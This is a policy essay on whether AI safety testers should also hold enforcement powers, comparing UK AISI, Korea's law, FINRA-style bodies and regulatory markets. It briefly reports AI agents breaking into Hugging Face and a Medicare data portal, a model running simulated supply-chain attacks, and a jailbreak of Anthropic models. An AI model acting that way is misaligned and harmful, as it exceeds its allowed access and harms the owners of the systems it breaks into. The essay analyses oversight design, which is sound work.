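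The comparison with pilots is imperfect because the FAA also agreed to waive penalties for most unintentional mistakes that pilots report, and nobody has promised AI developers anything similar. UK AISI briefs ministers, who could respond to a bad result with a public warning or a new law. Removing developers' names wouldn't help, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. A developer that shares by choice can also stop sharing when its results get worse. Nor does an evaluator's lack of enforcement powers guarantee openness. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

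Another argument for separation is that it could help recruitment. Researchers may turn down a company salary to do interesting research for the state, but be much less willing to do so for case files and legal deadlines. The EU AI Office's hiring troubles fit this argument, but they have other possible causes, such as its tight budget, so comparing the UK and EU bodies can't isolate the effect of legal powers. However, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a regulator, employs thousands of scientists, and some researchers might even prefer a body whose findings have consequences.

 

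Advocates of separation also worry that combining the two roles makes testing less honest. A combined body has a reason to overlook later evidence that it was wrong to clear a model, and to exaggerate the evidence against a model it wants to block. Its testers may also stop writing down their doubts if a developer's lawyers will search every draft for them. But a separate tester without powers needs the developer's goodwill to get the next model, so it has a reason to soften unwelcome findings. A combined body can protect its testers by, for example, putting them in a different division from the officials who decide and publishing their results before the decision.

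### The case for combining them

A body with legal powers can require a developer to hand over a model. UK AISI had to ask, and in the autumn of 2026 its requests did not always succeed. But legal powers only work on companies that want to stay in the country. The leading developers are American and Chinese, and they could keep a model out of Britain to avoid handing it over. A legal demand can obtain specified items, such as documents or model weights, but it is unlikely to obtain an engineer's hunch about where the model might be dangerous, which can save testers weeks.

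Enforcement powers would also let a testing body act on what it finds. When GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in UK AISI's simulations, the institute could not require anything of OpenAI. A regulator could have demanded an explanation or a delay. But a body that both tests and enforces could act on a mistaken finding, and UK AISI has made mistakes, including the faulty prompt in its July tests. A separate regulator would have to be persuaded before it acted, and might catch such an error.

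The argument about expertise is harder to answer. Few people can build a convincing test of a frontier model, and two public bodies would compete for them. A separate regulator could avoid most of the duplication by commissioning tests from the evaluator, but it would still need some technical staff of its own. Otherwise it could not tell a strong report from a weak one, and the evaluator would in effect make the decisions without being accountable for them.

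### Britain's plan to compel testing

Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, planned a short bill that would have required them to hand over models to the institute for testing, the Guardian reported in June 2025. He also wanted to make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not direct day to day. The law would have guaranteed the institute access to models, and the institute would have remained a tester.

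The government delayed the bill, partly because it wanted to align with the Trump administration, and then let it lapse. In 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the technology department that had worked on it. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reports that ministers admitted in September that parts of the department had still not been reassigned.

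By then the July accidents had revived the question. In a letter on 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September and said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later ministers still had not agreed how far the rules should go or which risks they should cover, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

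On 12 October, Narayan did announce one legal change. The government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and so that the incidents can be reviewed properly. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, notes that many details were still undecided. A security company's policy director told him that the duty would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined an incident. Existing regulators, such as Ofgem for energy, enforce the cyber rules that the bill updates. If they also enforce the AI amendments, Britain will have separated testing from this part of enforcement without having decided to on principle.

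### "Guardrails for growth"

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry the day after Narayan's speech. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave, and the committee then put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. UK AISI appeared last, alongside senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

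The committee published *Guardrails for growth* five weeks later, on 18 November. The committee called UK AISI's work "invaluable", attributed it to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants to protect both. But cooperation has limits beyond access and incident reporting, because nobody can make a developer act when its safety assessment is more optimistic than the government's.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in British law. No public body has the power to obtain a model, require incident reports, or restrict or halt a model's deployment. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release, have their claims independently verified, or contain models properly during training and internal use. The committee also found too few safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model's weights, and too little protection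 for whistleblowers and people whom AI harms. The most basic gap is that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.

The committee reportedly wants a regulator separate from UK AISI to hold the power to halt models. That would fit its written position that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risk is acceptable, and that research institutions should inform those decisions. On this view, a tester can establish that a model completes an attack in three runs out of ten, but whether the country should tolerate that is a political question. The committee did not think a regulator would be enough, and suggested that Britain may also need a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

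British governments normally reply to such reports within two months, so a formal answer is due in January 2027. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November, when Byrne questioned him in Parliament. UK AISI had just warned him by letter, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham set out four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He said the independent experts doing the checks might even work inside the companies.

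The principles echo the report of Byrne's committee in substance, as Byrne thought, but Burnham offered them as the start of an international agreement, which he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. At home, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) offers companies UK AISI's help with independent evaluation and asks them to be transparent. It does not propose a new regulator or a power to stop a release.

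Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, explained the reluctance on 6 December. He told the BBC that a law to slow frontier AI would be counterproductive if Britain lost access to the best models as a result, and that no country could solve the problem alone (Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). This is a serious objection for a medium-sized market. But keeping its arrangements voluntary did not stop Britain's users from losing two Anthropic models in June, or its testers from losing access to new models in September. Reynolds was also answering calls to slow development, and a duty to submit models for testing would be a smaller demand.

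Australia, a smaller market than Britain, seems less worried. Its government proposed an AI safety regulator after an AI agent got into a Medicare data portal, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

### Korea divides the work by law

South Korea already has a version of the arrangement that the Commons committee reportedly wants. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, allows the science ministry to run an AI safety institute, which studies risks, develops evaluation methods and works with foreign institutes. The enforcement powers belong to the minister. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a very high threshold, must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the ministry. If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, send inspectors and order the company to stop or correct what it is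 doing.

In principle, a Korean scientist can help a company test a model without being the official who may later penalise it. But the institute and the inspectors answer to the same ministry, which weakens the separation. A cautious company would assume that what it tells one will reach the other.

It is not yet known whether the Act's arrangement works under pressure. The ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is trivial for a frontier developer. A company might still obey to protect its reputation or its Korean business. Even so, Korea's example is better evidence of how to write a division of roles into law than of whether enforcement succeeds.

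### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the United States showed what can happen when a government can stop a model but has no settled way of using its testers. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reconstructs the episode. Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary. About a day later, on 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person.

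The restriction applied to foreigners anywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and the public did not get Fable 5 back until 30 June.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its rules on "deemed exports", which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It is doubtful that this covers a chatbot. A *Harvard Law Review* analysis pointed out that when a foreigner sends a question to a model on an American server, the software never leaves the country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

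As far as is publicly known, the technical judgement came from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also sells its own models. Rasser found it unclear whether any third party had checked the finding. Anthropic said Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Independent checking and detail matter here because a jailbreak alone is not unusual, as UK AISI's red team has shown. A competent tester would have asked how much harm the jailbreak made possible, whether rival models had the same weakness, and whether a better filter would fix it. The answers might have justified the shutdown, or only a much smaller remedy.

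Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of frontier models, along with emergency powers designed for the purpose. He responds to the objection that industry would capture such an agency by replying that in June one company's unchecked claim had already decided what happened to another company's product. His argument is persuasive about the need for a standard procedure, but it does not settle whether the reviewers should hold the emergency powers. Requiring the commerce secretary to obtain advice from a separate tester would also have provided such a procedure.

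### Two older regulators

Advocates of separation can point to the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In the early 1970s, some engineers working on reactor safety for the commission doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the commission assumed, and critics accused it of playing down the engineers' concerns. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the promotional and research work to another new agency.

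But Congress separated regulation from promotion, and the same law gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own research office, which let it investigate for itself. The case therefore supports keeping AI enforcement away from officials whose job is to help the industry grow, but gives little reason to deny a regulator its own laboratory. The separation also did not remove the old promotional attitude at once; after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that it still influenced the new regulator.

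The FDA combines the roles. Companies test their own drugs, the agency's scientists examine the data, and the agency can refuse approval. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Under the law of the time, the company could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey repeatedly found the evidence inadequate and asked for more, which restarted the 60 days each time, until doctors in Europe connected the drug with severe birth defects. If she could only have advised the company, it would probably have started selling the drug before then.

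The FDA also shows how a combined body can go wrong. It approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, a scientist in the agency's drug safety office, told the Senate that his superiors had pressed him to soften his findings, and that the office that approved drugs dominated the one that watched for harm afterwards. Advocates of separation fear much the same thing. Congress responded in 2007 by strengthening the FDA's powers over drugs already on sale, but kept approval and safety monitoring in the same agency.

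### Five days before a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on a Monday. On the Wednesday before, government testers find that it can break into a type of records system that many hospitals use, and that the developer's filters do not prevent this.

Under voluntary testing, the testers repeat the runs to rule out a mistake and call the developer that evening. Its engineers reproduce the attack on Thursday. The company can then delay the release, improve the filters, restrict the model to approved customers or go ahead. A rival may be about to launch, so delay is expensive. Meanwhile, the testers can tell ministers and the national cyber agency, which can help hospitals protect their systems. If the company releases the model anyway, the testers can publish a warning, but too much detail would help attackers, and after a public quarrel the company might deny them access to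 its next model.

If the bodies are separate, Wednesday's events are the same, but the outcome then depends on whether the testers may pass the finding to the regulator. If they do so on Thursday, the regulator's staff still have to understand the evidence, hear the company's reply and write an order that will survive in court. Under an ordinary procedure this would take weeks, and the model would be on sale long before the order was ready. The regulator therefore needs a power to impose a short pause, perhaps of two weeks, based on the testers' report. If the company plans to publish the weights, that pause is the only chance to prevent them from spreading.

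A combined body could order the pause on Thursday without explaining the finding to another agency. But the company would have known from the start that the testers could stop its launch, so it might have sent them the model as late as the law allowed and answered their questions only through lawyers. The testers might then not have found the problem by Wednesday. If the finding came from an error in the test set-up, the people who made the error would also have stopped the release, so the company would need a quick appeal to someone outside the body.

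Suppose, with invented numbers, that voluntary testers find 80% of such problems in time and developers fix 60% of those, so 48% of all the problems get fixed. If a combined body could get 95% of its findings fixed, it would match that by finding only about 51% of the problems, even after a large loss of candour. But if developers already fix 90% of findings voluntarily, the combined body would have to find about 76%, and a small loss of candour would cancel its advantage. The calculation leaves out the harm of stopping safe models, but it shows why it would be useful to know how often developers fix what testers report.

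Separate bodies face the same trade-off in their rule for sharing information. If the tester passes every finding to the regulator, developers will treat it as part of the regulator, but if it passes on none, the regulator may not learn of a danger the tester found until after the release. A compromise is to keep ordinary findings confidential and require the tester to report any that exceed a published level of danger. Similarly, the confidentiality of NASA's reporting system for pilots does not cover accidents or crimes. For AI, somebody would first have to define that level, and the Commons committee found that Britain has not done so.

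## Could an industry-funded body under state supervision do the job?

In the summer of 2026 many American technology leaders backed a plan for a single body outside the government to handle rules and testing for frontier models. AI companies would pay for this self-regulatory organisation and help to run it, and a federal agency would supervise it. The plan was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers.

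### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation funded by its members' fees, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Membership is compulsory for brokerages that deal with the public, so they cannot escape the rules by leaving. The rules have the force of law, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, oversees them. Thomas (2026) notes in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the SEC can also rewrite the rules but seldom does.

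FINRA's examiners inspect brokerages' records to check, for example, whether a broker traded a client's savings excessively to earn commission. If they find a breach, the firm can settle the case or contest it before a FINRA panel. If it loses, it can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Penalties range from fines to expulsion. FINRA keeps the fines separate from its operating budget and restricts how it spends them (FINRA, 2026), which gives its staff less reason to fine firms for the income.

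FINRA's board has 12 public governors, ten industry governors and the chief executive. The public majority goes back to 1996, when the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, which owned the Nasdaq stock market, had failed to police it and was too heavily influenced by Nasdaq's dealers. The SEC ordered the predecessor to bring in independent governors.

On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC for permission to reverse this. Industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two seats, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). On the smallest board allowed, that would be seven to five. FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006, and that professional staff decide enforcement cases. It may be right about Nasdaq, but the change would end the majority held by independent governors. Just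 over three months before the request, in July, Thomas had described those governors as a primary defence against capture, which is when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates.

FINRA's record on enforcement is mixed. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labeled none in the first year, although a consultancy that advises securities lawyers found at least 13 that deserved it. About 30% of the brokers FINRA punishes remain active in the industry, according to a study cited in The Daily Upside's *Why FINRA Might Overhaul Its Arbitration System*. None of this shows that a government agency would have done better with the same firms.

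Other critics think FINRA has too much power. Peirce argued in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that FINRA is not really a self-regulator, because it is a private organisation exercising control that the government enforces.

### Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis (14 July 2026), calls for a US-led standards body modeled on FINRA. Hassabis heads Google DeepMind, so the body would test his own company's models.

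The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model. Its developer would share it for review before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would join in where national security was involved. Developers would help design the early tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

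Participation would be voluntary until the process had been shown to work. After that, any frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis wrote that companies would submit models "up to 30 days" before release, which a company could satisfy by handing over a model the day before, although Kahn reports the period as at least 30 days. Hassabis also gave no test or deadline for ending the voluntary phase. Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, who criticised the voluntary approach and called for both a precise roadmap to mandatory rules and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Without a timetable, the companies that pay for the body would have a say in when it could start refusing their models.

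Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

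Companies had reason to like the proposal, because the government had restricted Anthropic's models in June with no settled procedure. Pay and political independence are better reasons to support it. Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay. UK AISI's salary cap causes a similar problem. Thomas also points out that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, an American president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but could not dismiss the board of a private non-profit. In the United States, a private body might therefore be more independent of politicians than a public one.

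### From a White House plan to an accord

Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan. Claims Journal reprinted the story as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). According to the report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, and the SEC would supervise the new body. The report relied on anonymous sources, who said that President Trump had not yet seen the plan. It was unclear who would pay or what the tests would cover.

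The SEC would be an odd choice of supervisor. It has more experience than any other agency in overseeing self-regulatory organisations, but Thomas notes that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge a test of biological or cyber weapons. He would build the supervisor around US CAISI instead.

The administration was reportedly still considering the idea on 3 September (Washington Examiner, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026). On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed something much lighter, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working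 with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

The accord could be a first step, since Hassabis's plan also began with voluntary participation. But Hassabis wanted an outside body to test the models from the start, whereas companies handle internal controls and board oversight themselves. A company can also leave a voluntary accord, unlike a brokerage, which cannot leave FINRA and stay in business. By early December neither Hassabis's body nor Bessent's version seemed to exist.

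### Objections to a FINRA for AI

The most useful criticism came from people who thought the idea could work. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published on 23 July, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy raised five problems that the body's designers had not solved. Nguyen was formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser, and Duffy works on digital policy at the Council on Foreign Relations.

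AI differs most from stockbroking in its implications for national security. Testing a frontier model, unlike examining a brokerage, might produce a military secret, and a body with early access to every company's models would be a prime target for spies. Without help from the intelligence agencies, the body could miss dangers that an adversary would find first, but if the agencies took too much control, it would become their subsidiary. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a small group with security clearances should tell the testers about real threats without writing the tests. The body would publish ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classify the most dangerous details.

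They also doubt that the body would have enough legitimacy. Allied governments would be reluctant to accept an American body that industry paid for, and the public would distrust one that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. The dispute over British testing in September made the concern about allies more convincing, because the White House had asked to go first partly on the grounds that the companies were American. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve board seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, which might help but would not stop the White House from making another such request.

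They note that companies now grant access to their models one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements, and employ most of the people who can test models well. They would make each company commit both money and access for several years, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. They also want evaluation to offer a career of its own, so that evaluators don't treat it only as a step toward a job at an AI company.

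On measurement, they object that the science of testing frontier models is unsettled and that a certificate loses its value when the model changes. UK AISI's results for two versions of Mythos Preview show how quickly that can happen. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring. This avoids certifying a snapshot that goes out of date, but, as with a management standard, a company can follow a good process and still release a dangerous model.

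The remaining problem is that industry funding threatens the body's independence. One proposal would split the work into three parts with separate funding. The first is safety specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean and which AI companies should not fund. The second is the shared equipment for testing, which companies could pay for through an engineering group such as MLCommons. The third is the evaluations themselves, which institutions with a record of serving the public would run. For example, RAND, which has experience of classified research, could work with a civil-rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

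Suppose the specification says that a model must not be able to take over a defended hospital network. A company could pay for the simulated hospital but have no power to change that requirement. The company might still influence the result, because whoever builds the network decides how hard it is to break into. The neutral money for specifications would also have to come from Congress or charities, and Congress has not been generous to US CAISI. But specifications are probably the cheapest of the three parts, since writing them takes experts but little computing.

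### Would it repeat the failure of credit ratings?

Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled mortgages into bonds and paid agencies such as Moody's to rate how safe the bonds were. A bank that expected a poor rating from one agency could go to another, so the agencies had a reason to give generous ratings. A federal inquiry later found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

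The comparison only partly fits a FINRA for AI. A developer could not shop around if there was only one examiner, and it could not stop paying once membership became compulsory. Companies would have to apply pressure through the board and the budget. Thomas would reduce that pressure by charging the firms that supply computing power, within legal upper and lower limits. Those firms would pass the cost on to all their customers. The comparison fits much better during Hassabis's voluntary phase, because a developer that disliked its results could withdraw both its models and its money.

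Mistakes by AI evaluators would also be harder to detect than those of credit rating agencies. Falling house prices exposed the bad ratings within a few years, but a lenient verdict on the biological weapons information a model can provide might go unnoticed until somebody used that information. A law requiring every model to pass a test would not fix this, because it would guarantee the testers' income even if their verdicts were wrong. Rating agencies had the same guarantee, since regulators had written credit ratings into their rules and banks had to buy them whether or not they were accurate.

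### Private regulators with a licence

The risk of shopping around returns if several private bodies compete for the work. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, defend such a system. They think that governments struggle to turn laws into technical requirements quickly enough, and that industry standards leave choices about values to unelected people.

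In this design, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must then hire a licensed regulator. A regulator of banks might, for example, build software that automatically samples a bank's transactions and checks how its AI systems handled them. Regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could work in several countries if each country licensed them.

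| | FINRA-style body | Regulatory markets |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed rules | The body, with a public agency's approval | Each private regulator |
| Who pays | The industry, through fees or a levy | Each company, as a customer |
| Can a company choose its examiner? | No | Yes, among those with a licence |
| Main protection against leniency | Independent governors and a public supervisor | Government audits of the regulators' results |

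The government's audits have to prevent the market from rewarding the most lenient regulator. They could work well for fraud. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government allows 50 fraudulent payments per million. If one regulator's banks average 40 and another's average 90, officials know to question the second regulator's licence. But if no client of either regulator has ever caused a catastrophe, officials can't tell from outcomes which regulator is careful. They would have to test some AI models themselves and compare their findings with the regulators'. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets will not suit every case, and catastrophic risks from frontier models look like one of the harder cases.

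Illinois has chosen a simpler model in SB 315, which it adopted in July 2026 and which takes effect at the start of 2027. The law will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first American state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

An annual audit can check whether a company keeps its safety promises, but it is too infrequent to test each model. Anthropic alone released or updated several leading models between April and September 2026. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, an auditor who is too strict may lose the client. The EU tries to limit a similar conflict by requiring the Commission to consider an outside expert's recent contracts with AI developers. Illinois will not have results to compare until 2028 at the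 earliest.

### What the state would still have to do

Under either route, elected politicians would have to decide how much risk the public should accept, make participation compulsory and decide which companies it covers. Thomas would leave the choice of companies to the public supervisor, because established companies could otherwise set the boundary to their own advantage. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* (Steele, 2026) similarly concludes from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

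The state also needs the power to act when the private body does not. Thomas would let the supervisor demand a rule by a deadline and write one itself if the private body's response was inadequate. The supervisor could punish a developer directly, or the private body for failing to enforce its rules. Open-weight models need public rules too, since a foreign developer that gives its model away has little reason to pay for an American test. Thomas suggests a public register of approved open models, with the government paying for the tests.

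Blocking a release might also require government approval. In November 2024 a federal appeals court prevented FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. If courts treated an AI body the same way, and its testers found a serious danger five days before a launch, the body would need a public agency to approve the ban within those five days.

That agency would need enough technical staff to understand the finding and enough access to models to check the private testers' work. The SEC does not have such staff. US CAISI has some, but in the summer of 2026 it had no basis in law and no permanent director. Industry money could pay for engineers and computing that Congress has not funded, but the government would still have to build a competent supervisor before it could safely rely on the engineers' work.

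## Should the mandate cover only severe risks from frontier models, or wider harms too?

The government has to decide what AI testers should look for, whoever does the testing. Nguyen and colleagues expected the public to distrust an industry-funded body that ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Critics of the public institutes have made a similar complaint about their focus on weapons and cyberattacks. Defenders reply that a hundred or so specialists can't study everything.

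### Which systems, and which harms

A government setting a safety body's mandate makes two choices, though people often discuss them as a single choice between narrow and broad. The first is which systems to cover, from frontier models alone to any software that uses AI. The second is which harms to cover. Some bodies look only at mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, while others add bias, fraud, lost jobs or damage to children's mental health.

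Which harms the mandate covers and which models it covers are separate questions. A body confined to catastrophic risks would miss a frontier chatbot that can encourage a teenager to hurt herself. Confining the body to frontier models would exclude a small image generator that can produce child abuse images on a home computer, as well as a specialised biological model that might help someone design a pathogen even if it can't hold a conversation.

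| Body | Systems | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mainly frontier models, open and closed | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and crime, with some work on social effects |
| US CAISI | Commercial AI, American and foreign | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign influence and hidden backdoors |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models, and systems a company builds on its own model | Large-scale risks, including manipulation; also copyright |
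| Singapore's institute | Models and the applications built on them | Unsafe or biased answers across languages and cultures |
| Canada's institute | AI of many kinds, including robots | Deepfakes, bias against dialects, risks from agents |
| China's CAC | Generative services offered to the public | Political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, unreliable answers |

The EU covers more than its row shows, because the AI Act also regulates hiring software and other high-risk systems, though it leaves most of them to national authorities. Britain has no such law to back its institute. Ministers said their promised AI bill was about "tomorrow's models, not today's". In published evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a witness objected that such a narrow bill would do little about recent systems like ChatGPT.

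### What the renamings changed

When the British government founded its institute in November 2023, it promised to explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives the official reasons. Ministers wanted the name to reflect risks with security implications, and they hoped a clearer focus would raise public confidence in AI and so help the economy grow. Ten days later Kyle told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that the change also matched public expectations, but he cited no evidence of those expectations.

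Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These claims are hard to reconcile with the 2023 promise, although severe risks were prominent from the beginning. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, describes the original institute as a response to dangers such as chemical weapons and runaway superintelligence.

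The renaming also gave the institute a criminal misuse team, which would study fraud and other crimes with the Home Office and look for ways to stop abusers from making sexual images of children. Offenders can make such images with small open models, so this part of the mandate covers models well below the frontier. Kyle kept loss of control in scope too, telling the committee that the government had to consider risks from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

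Critics had different concerns. Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, thought the government was shifting its focus from safety to national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. She feared that superficial testing could make military uses of AI appear safe. She also wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships, and the government had announced one with Anthropic on the same day. Her complaint concerns the rigour of the security testing, so it would apply even if the institute had kept its work on bias.

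The United States renamed its AI safety body on 3 June 2025 and gave more political reasons. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security. The renamed centre would be industry's main government contact for testing and resist foreign rules that Washington considered burdensome. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

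Lutnick mentioned neither bias nor loss of control, and the omission of loss of control is the clearest difference from Kyle's version. WIRED had already reported in March 2025 that a new agreement dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills expected of the institute's research partners, and added a request to reduce "ideological bias".

Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the American change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. US CAISI has gone on testing models for dangerous capabilities, including Kimi K3 with the British, as MacKenzie's reading suggests, but Carvao was right that the institute's wider purpose had changed. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its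 AI Safety Institute* (2025) similarly describes a greater emphasis on commercial AI's potential alongside continued work on safety and vulnerabilities.

Lutnick also widened the American mandate in one respect, telling the centre to look for "malign foreign influence" in rival countries' models. In September 2025 the centre reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The American government was therefore still testing models for political content, but it was now most interested in foreign ones.

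### Persuasion research under a security mandate

UK AISI's largest study of social effects began before the institute was renamed and continued afterwards. From December 2024 to May 2025, researchers from the institute and several universities ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in December 2025, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive and whether only the owners of the biggest models could build a very persuasive one.

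Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model, and then rated the statement again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 issues. They told the model which side to argue and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or citing facts. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the model's effect as the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

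The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by nearly 12 points. In an earlier experiment, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it wrote. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of those conversations remained a month later.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. The researchers estimated that ten times as much training computation would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than half a point on average.

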